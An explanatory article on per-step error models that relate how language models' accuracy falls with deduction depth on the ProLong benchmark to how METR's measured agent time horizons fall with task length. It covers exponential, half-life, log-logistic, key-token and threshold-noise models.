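# Per-step error models of deduction depth and AI agent task horizons

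## The two curves and the error rate proposed to link them

Large language models do worse on long problems than on short ones. Researchers have measured this decline in two separate ways. Some give a model logic problems of increasing depth and record how often it reaches the right answer. Others test AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line to carry out a task over many actions. They give the agents software tasks of increasing length and record how often the agents finish them. In both cases, plotting the success rate against depth or length produces a falling curve.

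A per-step error model describes such a decline mathematically. It treats a long problem as a chain of steps that must all be correct, and gives each step a probability of error. In the simplest version, that probability is the same for every step. If it were also the same for logic problems and software work, one error rate would explain both curves.

### Deduction and its depth

A deduction derives a conclusion from given facts by applying rules. Suppose we are given that Ada is a clerk, and there are four rules: every clerk is an employee; every employee holds a badge; anyone who holds a badge may enter the archive; and anyone who may enter the archive may borrow the ledger. It takes four inferences to work out that Ada may borrow the ledger. Ada is a clerk, so she is an employee, so she holds a badge, so she may enter the archive, so she may borrow the ledger. None of these inferences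 is difficult, but each one after the first uses the result of the one before, so a mistake in the second leaves the third and fourth unsupported.

Deduction depth is the number of inferences on the longest chain from the given facts to the conclusion, which here is four. A proof can contain more inferences than its depth when a rule has more than one condition. For example, if the last rule also required Ada to live in the town, and that followed in one inference from a given address, the proof would contain five inferences but still have depth four, because the extra inference is on a separate, shorter branch.

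*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) introduces ProLong, a benchmark that tests models on deep deductions without making the individual inferences harder. Prolog is a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. The problems use bare symbols instead of real-world terms such as "clerk" and "archive", so a model cannot rely on what it already knows about the world.

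A generator builds each problem backwards from its conclusion. It creates a rule that would imply the conclusion, then treats each of the rule's conditions as a new conclusion that needs its own rule, ending a branch when it reaches a plain fact. More rounds make the problem deeper, but the rules stay equally simple, with at most two objects per relation and no negation or recursion. Each relation has exactly one rule, so the solver never has to choose between routes or backtrack.

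Each set of rules and facts comes with one conclusion that follows and one that does not, so the benchmark is a balanced yes/no test. The generator keeps the second from following by altering a single fact. The benchmark has 200 questions at each even depth from 0 to 22, and an ordinary Prolog interpreter answers even the largest in half a second. Earlier benchmarks of this type, such as ProofWriter and ProntoQA, went no deeper than five steps.

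Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. All eight were close to perfect on shallow problems, but beyond depth 10 most were near 50%, the score expected from guessing. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, still had 67% accuracy at depth 20. Chance-corrected accuracy is a fairer measure because it adjusts for guessing. On a balanced yes/no test it is twice the accuracy minus one, which gives 34% for GPT-5.5 at depth 20.

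Deeper problems in this benchmark are also longer. The median problem has 133 tokens (words or pieces of words) at depth 0, about 2,500 at depth 10 and 62,000 at depth 22. Because the proof needs every rule and fact in the text, the total number of inferences also rises steeply, and a depth-22 problem involves far more than 22 of them. The number of steps in such a problem therefore depends on whether a step means one level of depth or one inference.

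### How METR measures a time horizon

The second curve comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI systems. Software work has no obvious counterpart to depth, so METR measures a task's length by its human task time, the time a skilled human needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the human task time at which the agent's fitted success rate equals a stated level, 50% unless another is given. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three suites.

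| Suite | Tasks | Human task time | Kind of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single small decisions that software developers make |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Machine-learning research engineering |

One of the shortest tasks is to say which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

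METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. The researchers collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of its successful attempt times, an average taken on a logarithmic scale so that one very slow attempt does not dominate. Kwa and colleagues had no human attempts for 21 of the tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

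Each agent then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's later practice. Every run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance.

The last stage is to fit a curve to the results. METR uses a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human task time, which amounts to the formula

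S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the probability of success on a task of human task time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls around that point. Both h and β are fitted separately for each agent. For an agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. This agent's 80% horizon is four times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is close to the real pattern of four to six times shorter that Kwa and colleagues found.

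METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times used to measure difficulty are those of people new to the job. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software issues to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates matched the contractors' times rather than the maintainers'. A "two-hour task" might therefore take someone familiar with the work a few minutes.

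METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side. It wants tasks that nobody can trivially split up, and its example is debugging a complex system in which every fix exposes new problems. In this respect, the length of a METR task is closer to the depth of a deduction than to the total number of inferences in it.

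### Horizons from 2019 to November 2026

The first results covered models from 2019 to early 2025. The oldest, OpenAI's GPT-2, had a horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days (about seven months) over this period, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

Within a year, METR was running short of tasks long enough to measure the models. To locate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of longer tasks, which the agent mostly fails. The tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in a February progress report. An enlarged suite that METR (2026) had announced in January contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them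 and estimated the rest.

METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff, attributed the wide interval to the benchmark's near-saturation and wrote that the specific number should not be taken literally. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time.

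METR responded with a new set of tasks that would take people far longer to complete, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The current figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20. According to coverage by The Information, relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The work-week figure comes without a success rate, so it cannot be read as a 50% horizon.

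The human completion times have become less reliable as the tasks have grown longer. Faisal reports that most of the times in the new suite are estimates. Analysts also disagree about how far to trust the fitted curve and individual horizons, though a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

### The single-rate hypothesis

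The simplest explanation for the two falling curves is that they have the same cause. A step is one unit of work that must be right for the task to succeed. The per-step error rate, ε, is the probability of an error at a step, given that all earlier steps were right. The single-rate hypothesis is that a given model has one small ε, which is the same at the first step as at the last, and the same in a logic problem as in a software task. Each step of a long task is then no harder than a step of a short one, but there are more of them, so the probability of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. With an ε of 0.01, a model would get through 100 steps about 37% of the time.

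An error here is a mistake that makes the task fail. If an agent mistypes a command, sees the error message and corrects it, that step does not count as an error. This matters for agents because they get feedback as they work. In a sample of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues found that the older GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 cases, compared with 2 of 32 for the later o1. Recovering from more mistakes would lower ε, as would making fewer of them.

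Much of the interest in the hypothesis is practical, because time horizons are expensive to measure. The tasks have to be designed, skilled people have to be paid to attempt them, and timing a week-long task takes a week. Even with the tasks in place, a new model needs about a thousand runs, some of which human reviewers must check for cheating, and METR puts the whole process at one to two weeks or more. A deduction test costs much less to prepare, because a short program can generate any number of problems at any depth, with answers that are certain. If the same ε governed both curves, a developer could estimate it from a deduction test and predict how an agent would do on month-long projects that nobody has timed.

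For that prediction to work, both curves must have the right shape. A constant error rate produces an exponential decline, but the curve METR fits is not exponential. Under METR's formula, the agent in the earlier example, with a two-hour horizon, has a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task, whereas an exponential through the same two-hour point would give it 6%. The deduction curve may not fit either, because the models in ProLong score near the ceiling for several levels before they drop, and it is unclear whether any constant error rate can produce that pattern.

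The error rate must also be constant, which a well-fitting curve would not establish. Errors might become more likely as a task goes on and the model has more text to keep track of. In ProLong, the amount of text rises with depth, so a decline that seems to come from accumulating steps may partly come from the length of the problem. Tasks of equal length might also differ greatly in difficulty, and the average over many tasks could then follow a smooth curve that doesn't fit any single task.

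The two curves also use different units. The horizontal axis of one counts inferences and that of the other counts human minutes, so even two constant error rates could not be compared without knowing how many inferences go into a minute of work. Expressing both in "steps" would not solve this, because steps vary widely in length. Kwa and colleagues describe the SWAA tasks, which take people as little as one second, as single-step tasks, but they also describe ten minutes as enough for the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, such as configuring a common open-source package. A ten-minute step is 600 times as long as a one-second step, so an error rate per step that implies a one-hour horizon with one-second steps implies a 600-hour horizon with ten-minute steps.

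## What a constant error rate per step predicts

Once we choose the size of a step, such as one inference or one minute of human work, the simplest per-step error model rests on four assumptions:

- Every step has the same error rate, ε.
- Errors are independent, so getting one step right does not change the odds on the next.
- Any error makes the whole task fail.
- We know the number of steps, n.

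A model gets the first step right with probability 1 − ε, the first two with probability (1 − ε)², and all n with probability

P(success) = (1 − ε)^n ≈ exp(−εn)

The approximation works for small error rates because ln(1 − ε) is then close to −ε. With an ε of 1% and 100 steps, the exact formula gives 36.6% and the approximation gives 36.8%. With an ε of 20% and 10 steps, the two results are further apart, at 10.7% and 13.5%.

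The exponential formula requires only that ε, the chance of an error at a step given that all earlier steps were right, be the same at every step. The steps need not be independent, because by the chain rule of probability the chance of getting every step right is the product of the conditional success rates. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) expresses success as this product for questions that require a model to link several facts in sequence. If the first error is fatal, later errors make no difference, so a model whose mistakes come in bursts will fail no more often than one with the same ε whose mistakes come singly.

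The formula also gives a lower limit: if no step has an error rate above ε, the probability of success is at least (1 − ε)^n. Wan and colleagues simplify this to 1 − nε, which is accurate only when nε is small. For 100 steps with a 1% error rate per step, it gives 0% instead of 37%.

### From an error rate to a horizon

To find how many steps a model can complete at a required success rate s, set (1 − ε)^n equal to s and take logarithms:

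n = ln(s) / ln(1 − ε)

| Error rate per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 0.1% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.01% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes every horizon about ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to argue that small gains in step accuracy produce large gains in horizon length. For example, raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% extends the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693.

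Sinha and colleagues also calculate the step accuracy needed for the horizon to keep doubling. A model with a one-step horizon has a step accuracy of 50%. The first four doublings require accuracies of 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, and the tenth requires 99.93%. A single-step benchmark would show progress slowing almost to a halt while the horizon continued to grow exponentially. The calculation assumes constant step accuracy and no self-correction, but they found in their experiments that step accuracy falls as a task goes on.

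A small ε is hard to measure with short problems. A model with an error rate of 0.01% per step has a 90% chance of answering 1,000 separate one-step questions without a mistake, so those questions could hardly distinguish it from a model with a rate of 0.001%, whose horizon is ten times longer. On chains of 5,000 steps, the two models would succeed 61% and 95% of the time. A deduction test can predict long horizons only if its chains are long enough for the model to fail on some of them.

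### Half-lives

Software work does not divide into steps that anyone can count, so the model needs a version for continuous time. Let λ be the hazard rate, the rate of failure at the next moment of a task, given no failure so far. Divide a task of t minutes into n short intervals, each with a failure probability of λt/n. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λt/n)^n, and as the intervals shrink this approaches

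S(t) = exp(−λt)

The success rate falls to 50% when t equals ln(2)/λ. As in METR's formula, t is human task time. This value of t is the half-life, h, which is the same as the 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed this constant-hazard model for the agents in METR's original study, by analogy with radioactive decay.

Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, because exp(−2λt) is the square of exp(−λt). An agent that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 81% of two-hour tasks. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work cannot complete a two-day task just by doing a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both days right.

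Horizons at different success rates also have fixed ratios. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, because ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is about 0.32. The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a half-life of 69 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about an hour. Ord calculated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026, the delay would be just under two years.

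A constant hazard is also memoryless, meaning that an agent that has worked correctly through ten hours of a task is as likely to get through the next hour without failing as one that has just started. Ord notes that this would be surprising in an agent that reasons, since one might expect its earlier work to help or hinder it.

When steps are measured in time, their size doesn't affect the prediction. An agent with a one-hour half-life has an error rate of 0.019% per one-second step, 1.15% per one-minute step and 10.9% per ten-minute step, and all three rates give the same curve of success rate against task length. This works because seconds convert into minutes at a fixed rate, whereas minutes don't convert into inferences at a fixed rate.

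### The same curve on a logarithmic axis

METR plots success against the logarithm of human task time, and the resulting curves look like a stretched, backwards S. Ord points out that an exponential has the same kind of shape on a logarithmic axis, so the shape alone doesn't rule one out. The table below compares an exponential with METR's log-logistic formula, using a slope β of 1.39 for the latter. Each row doubles the task length, so the rows would be evenly spaced on METR's axis.

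| Task length | Exponential | Log-logistic, β = 1.39 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h/8 | 92% | 95% |
| h/4 | 84% | 87% |
| h/2 | 71% | 72% |
| h | 50% | 50% |
| 2h | 25% | 28% |
| 4h | 6% | 13% |
| 8h | 0.4% | 5% |

The value 1.39 comes from matching the two curves at the midpoint. METR's formula makes the log odds of success, ln(S/(1 − S)), a straight line against ln(t), with a slope of −β. For the exponential, the corresponding slope is

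−ln(2) × (t/h) / (1 − S)

At the half-life, t/h is 1 and S is 0.5, so the slope is −2 ln(2), or −1.39. An agent with a constant hazard should therefore have a fitted β of about 1.39 if most of the tasks are close to its horizon. The match holds only near the half-life, because the exponential's slope changes with task length, from close to −1 for very short tasks to about −3 at four times the half-life. The fitted β would therefore partly depend on which tasks the agent attempted.

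The two curves differ by at most three percentage points on tasks up to twice the horizon, so they are hard to tell apart there. At eight times the horizon, the log-logistic curve gives a success rate 13 times higher, but both rates are so low that measuring them would take many runs. The comparison is especially difficult for the strongest agents because METR has too few long tasks.

### A straight-line test

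Taking the logarithm of the success formula gives a more direct test:

−ln(accuracy) = −ln(1 − ε) × n ≈ εn

If the error rate is constant, a plot of negative log accuracy against the number of steps is a straight line through the origin with a slope of about ε. For example, a model with an ε of 2% is 82% accurate at 10 steps, 67% at 20 and 45% at 40. The negative logarithms of these accuracies are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.81, which double each time the number of steps doubles. The same test works for agents with human task time on the horizontal axis, where the slope is the hazard rate.

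Departures from the line can help identify the cause. An upward bend means steps in longer problems are more error-prone, for instance because there is more text to keep track of. A downward bend means the conditional error rate falls with length. If the line is straight but meets the vertical axis above zero, the model loses some accuracy whatever the length, perhaps by misreading questions or giving answers in the wrong format. ProLong, the deduction benchmark, can measure this loss separately because it includes questions at depth 0, where the model only has to find a given fact.

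The test is most informative at intermediate accuracies, because one or two mistakes determine the result near the ceiling and the logarithm magnifies chance variation near zero. With 200 yes/no questions at each depth, as in ProLong, chance-corrected accuracy near zero has a standard error of about seven percentage points. A true value of 5% could easily produce a negative estimate, which has no logarithm.

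### When the assumptions fail

Minus log success still grows in proportion to the number of steps, n, when steps differ in difficulty, provided that short and long tasks contain the same mixture. It is roughly the sum of the steps' error rates, so its slope is the average error rate. If 90 steps of a 100-step task have an error rate of 0.1% and the other 10 have a rate of 5%, the chance of success is 55%, almost the same as if every step had the average rate of 0.59%. But the ten hard steps account for 85% of the decline on the log scale, so making the easy ones more reliable would barely help. When difficulty varies between tasks instead, the average success rate over all tasks falls more slowly than an exponential at long lengths, as Ord notes.

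Guessing puts a floor under accuracy. If a model that has lost its way still picks the right answer with probability g, its measured accuracy is

A = g + (1 − g)(1 − ε)^n

On a balanced yes/no test, g is one half and A levels off at 50% as n grows, so the plot of minus log accuracy flattens out even though the error rate per step has not changed. Rearranging the formula gives (A − g)/(1 − g) = (1 − ε)^n, and with g at one half the left side is 2A − 1, the usual chance-corrected accuracy. The correction also works if the model answers "no" whenever it fails to complete a proof, instead of guessing at random. Such a model would get all the "no" questions right and a fraction (1 − ε)^n of the "yes" questions, which gives the same average.

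Repair can change either the error rate or the shape of the success curve, depending on when it happens. Suppose an agent makes a mistake with probability m at each step. If it repairs the mistake with probability ρ before moving on, only unrepaired mistakes are fatal, so ε equals m(1 − ρ). The curve stays exponential, and repairing 90% of mistakes makes the horizon about ten times longer. But an agent might also recover at a later step. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) proposes a model of this with two states, on track and off track. If the agent leaves the track with probability m at each step and returns with probability ρ, its chance of being on track after n steps is ρ/(ρ + m) + [m/(ρ + m)](1 − m − ρ)^n. If m is 1% and ρ is 9%, success levels off near 90% as tasks get longer.

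### Steps and problem size

The number of steps can grow much faster than the apparent size of a problem. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the player must move the top N − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and move the other N − 1 back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, for a total of 2^N − 1. With 10 disks, the shortest solution has 1,023 moves.

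Counting each move as a step, an error rate of 0.1% gives these results:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Success stays high for small puzzles and then collapses as the number of disks grows, even though the error rate per step never changes. The models in ProLong showed a similar pattern, scoring near the ceiling on shallow problems before dropping toward chance. A constant error rate cannot produce this pattern if a step is one level of depth, because a model with a chance-corrected accuracy of 95% at depth 10 would still have 90% at depth 20. It might produce the pattern if a step is one inference, because the number of inferences in a ProLong problem rises steeply with depth. The straight-line test therefore has to use the number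 of steps on its horizontal axis, because using depth could make a constant error rate look like a rising one.

Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, compared puzzles whose solutions grow at different rates. In Block World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks, and the solution length grows in proportion to the number of blocks. A checker-jumping puzzle of size N needs (N + 1)² − 1 moves, or 120 at size 10. The researchers trained small language models on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on larger ones. The best model solved 84% of Block World puzzles at sizes 8 and 9 and 75% at size 10, but it solved no Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more than one disk.

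Mannem and colleagues attribute the difference partly to errors compounding over longer solutions. This reasonably explains a gradual decline like the one in Block World, but not the failure on the Tower of Hanoi. The two-disk version takes only three moves, so compounding could explain the failure only if the model got most moves wrong. More likely, the model never learned how to solve the puzzle.

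### LeCun's argument and *Faith and Fate*

The best-known use of the formula is an argument that language models have no long-term future. A slide in LeCun's MIT lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2023) calls autoregressive language models, which produce text one token at a time, "doomed". LeCun argued that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He concluded that this was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". LeCun (2024) repeated the slide word for word in a Harvard lecture with the same title. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, the slides for a New York University seminar add that the formula assumes independent errors.

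The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on the size of e and on whether errors are fatal. Miranda calculates that the half-life would be about 70 tokens if e is 1% and 700 tokens if it is 0.1%. A model would need an e of about 0.0007% to have a 50% chance of writing 100,000 tokens successfully. The formula does not rule out reaching that rate through training. The probability of success would still approach zero as length increased without limit, but this is also true for a person with any fixed chance of making an uncorrected mistake.

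Critics have mostly challenged the assumption that errors are fatal. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant objects that a model writing out its reasoning can notice a wrong answer and correct it, so the chance of a correct final answer can rise as the text gets longer. Another replies that a model trained on mostly correct text sees few examples of how to recover from its own kinds of mistakes. LeCun's formula therefore need not hold, though there is reason to expect recovery to be unreliable. Neither argument measures how often models recover. Miranda suggests settling the question by comparing how well the constant-rate and two-state models fit success rates at different lengths.

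An external check on each step can make errors rarer without changing the exponential decline in success. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a system that checks each result, tries again after a rejection and keeps the first result that passes. Suppose a hypothetical task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, the system allows 12 attempts per step, and 0.02% of accepted results are wrong. The system would then succeed at least 95.6% of the time. Allowing more attempts makes it less likely that a step ends without an accepted result, but it doesn't make accepted results more accurate. In the worst case, where nothing later repairs an accepted error, success still falls exponentially with the number of steps.

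LeCun's slide cites *Faith and Fate* (2023), in which Dziri, Lu and colleagues combined experiments with a proof. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a problem that involves choosing numbers from a list, and found that accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero as the problems grew. Their proof covers two kinds of task. For a task that applies one operation n times in a row, they assume that each step has a fixed probability ε of introducing an error and that, after an error, each step has a probability of at most c of returning to the right value by chance. The probability of success then tends toward a limit no higher than c/(c + ε), which is close to zero if lucky recoveries are much rarer than errors. For a task that combines the results of n separate operations, they assume that errors are independent, that the combining step is always right,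 and that wrong results are unlikely to combine into the right answer.

The proof assumes a constant error rate and derives an exponential decline from it. It does not show that language models meet this assumption. Dziri and colleagues note that the proof applies to any system, whatever its architecture, that carries out such reasoning with a fixed chance of error, which would include a person doing long multiplication by hand.

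Dziri and colleagues also found evidence that an error in the working does not always make the final answer wrong. When models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size that the training examples did not include, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. The researchers suggest that the models had memorized many of these answers from their original training data. Whatever the reason, some mistakes have no effect on the answer, so counting the mistakes in a model's written working can overestimate ε.

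## Models in which errors are unequal or correlated

LeCun's formula gives every token of an answer the same chance of ruining it. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only a few tokens carry much risk, so success should fall more slowly with length than the formula predicts. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that small inaccuracies build up inside a model and do no harm until they cross a threshold, so success should hold steady and then drop. In both theories errors still accumulate, but not at a single independent rate.

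### A few risky tokens

Arbuzov and colleagues separate key tokens from the rest. Key tokens depend on distant context or general knowledge, as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic do. Non-key tokens follow from grammar, common phrases or what the text has already established. If a text has n tokens and k of them are key, then

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key is the error rate at key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate at the others. Arbuzov and colleagues expect e_non to approach zero as context builds up, which would leave success depending almost entirely on k.

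The prediction then depends on how fast k grows with the length of the text. In the table below, e_key is 1%, other tokens carry no risk of error, and the first 1,000 tokens include 100 key tokens.

| Growth of key tokens | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to length | 37% | 2% | below 0.001% |
| With the square root of length | 37% | 13% | 2% |
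| With the logarithm of length | 37% | 30% | 24% |
| None after the first 100 | 37% | 37% | 37% |

If the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, the chance of success falls exponentially, as in the ordinary model. Logarithmic growth gives a power law, in which each quadrupling of length multiplies the chance of success by the same factor, here 0.82. If no new key tokens appear after some point, as might happen in a long text based on a fixed set of facts, extra length does not reduce the chance of success.

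These gentler curves also require e_non to fall quickly. At a constant e_non of 0.001%, a model would have a 37% chance of producing 100,000 non-key tokens without an error. Even if e_non fell in inverse proportion to a token's position in the text, the total risk would still grow with the logarithm of length. Arbuzov and colleagues do not estimate how fast e_non falls.

The best-supported part of the theory is that key tokens are scarce. Arbuzov and colleagues cite Fang and colleagues, who found that distant context substantially affects the prediction of about 9% of tokens in natural text. This measures dependence on context, not error. A digit in a sum might be easy to get wrong without depending on distant context, and a name that appeared 50 pages earlier might be easy to repeat.

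Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that k grows more slowly than length, but they are not consistent about it. In their section on evidence, they describe the ratio k/n as "small and stable", yet if 9% of tokens were key at every length, k would grow in proportion to n and success would fall exponentially. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k, e_key and e_non together on one benchmark, and that they have not fitted their predicted curves to data.

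In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for risky tokens directly. They collected 1,610 solutions to mathematics problems from seven small open models. At successive tokens in each solution, they had the model continue 64 times and counted how often it reached the right answer. A cliff token lowers this success rate by more than ten percentage points plus a margin for chance. In one solution, a model factorizing 1,092 wrote a 7 where a 3 belonged, and most continuations from there failed.

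The researchers found cliff tokens in 358 solutions. On one set of problems, Llama 3.1 8B got 60% right when they restarted its incorrect solutions just before the first cliff token, compared with 23% when they restarted just after it. A single token can therefore cause much of the loss in accuracy, although 32% of the solutions with a cliff token still ended in the right answer. The experiment does not establish how the number of cliff tokens grows with solution length, which the two-rate model depends on.

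In a follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) narrow the risk of error to a hard fraction of the key tokens, but they do not measure the size of that fraction. They argue that a constant error rate would predict almost no successes on problems with 130 operations, and they cite DeepSeek R1's accuracy of over 10% on such problems as evidence against it. But a constant ε of 1.7% per operation predicts 11%. They also cite METR's fitted curve as an example of slow decline, but METR chose the log-logistic formula in advance, so any data would have produced a curve of that form.

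The follow-up concedes that reliability "remains hard" when the number of hard decisions grows with the task, and gives chains of inferences and long agent tasks as examples. The single-rate hypothesis concerns these same two cases. A deduction of depth 20 needs at least 20 correct inferences, so the number of key decisions grows at least in proportion to depth. With a fixed error rate at each decision, the probability of success would again fall at least exponentially with depth. For deduction, the two-rate model mainly changes what counts as a step, from any token to a key decision.

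### Noise that builds up to a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli study tasks such as adding long numbers or reversing a list. Each task has one right answer, uses a small set of symbols and repeats the same operation many times. Only a few tokens matter at each step, such as two digits and a carry. Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, select tokens through attention, which multiplies each earlier token's contribution by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights are slightly wrong, irrelevant tokens add a little noise, and longer inputs contain more of these tokens.

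Raju and Netrapalli start their derivation from an imaginary transformer that does the task perfectly, and assume that the real model works like a copy of it with slightly wrong parameters. Before each output token, the two models produce vectors (lists of numbers) that differ by an error vector. The real model then outputs the token whose own vector is nearest to the one it produced, so a small error has no effect. The theory treats the token as wrong exactly when the error vector is longer than a threshold, τ, so the whole answer is right if every error vector is shorter than τ.

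Raju and Netrapalli then assume that this largest error can point in q independent directions, and that its size in each direction follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v. The accuracy is the probability that the sum of the q squared sizes is less than τ².

The last assumption links v to the complexity of the task, c, such as the number of digits or list items. If the errors from different tokens were independent, they would partly cancel and v would grow in proportion to c. Raju and Netrapalli argue that they tend to point the same way, because the same faulty parameters act on the same few symbols again and again. The total error then grows in proportion to c, and its variance in proportion to c². Writing v as σ²c², and defining r as qσ²/τ², gives

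accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here γ(s, y) is the incomplete gamma function, the integral of x^(s−1)e^(−x) from 0 to y, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The parameter r is a noise rate, not an error rate per step. The quantity rc² is the average squared error divided by the squared threshold, so typical errors reach the threshold when c is about 1/√r. Raju and Netrapalli interpret q as the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly compete with the right one.

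When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The table below uses an r of 0.0001 and compares the result with an exponential that has the same accuracy at c = 100.

| c | Threshold model | Exponential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 1,600 | 0.4% | 0.06% |

The threshold model stays near the ceiling for longer and then falls faster. For very long tasks, however, it has the higher accuracy, because its accuracy eventually follows a power law, and any power law eventually lies above any exponential decline. When y is small, γ(s, y) is close to y^s/s. Substituting q/2 for s and q/(2rc²) for y shows that accuracy eventually falls in proportion to c^(−q). With q = 2, doubling an already very long task cuts accuracy to about a quarter. The paper's main text gives an exponent twice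 as large, but its appendix matches this derivation.

Raju and Netrapalli reject the formula (1 − r)^n, where r is an independent error rate per output token, because it fits their data poorly and they expect errors to be correlated. If a model represents an early token incorrectly, it uses the same faulty representation throughout the answer. But correlation alone would not make accuracy plateau and then drop, because accuracy depends only on the error rate at each token when all earlier tokens are correct.

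*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for example, reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error. The higher rate resembles the self-conditioning found in other experiments, but it doesn't affect the chance of getting every step right. In the threshold model, the drop comes from noise that grows with task length. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (Gan, Liao and Liu, 2025) also obtains a faster-than-exponential drop, by assuming that the error rate rises at each step.

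### Tests of the threshold formula

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, usually with 200 problems at each length. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of linear transformations, choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, listing Tower of Hanoi moves, adding decimal numbers with and without a prescribed method, adding binary numbers, and multiplying by 7,869. They sent about 203,000 prompts and discarded the 1% of answers that their software could not read. All three models date from 2025, so the fitted values are a poor guide to current models' error rates.

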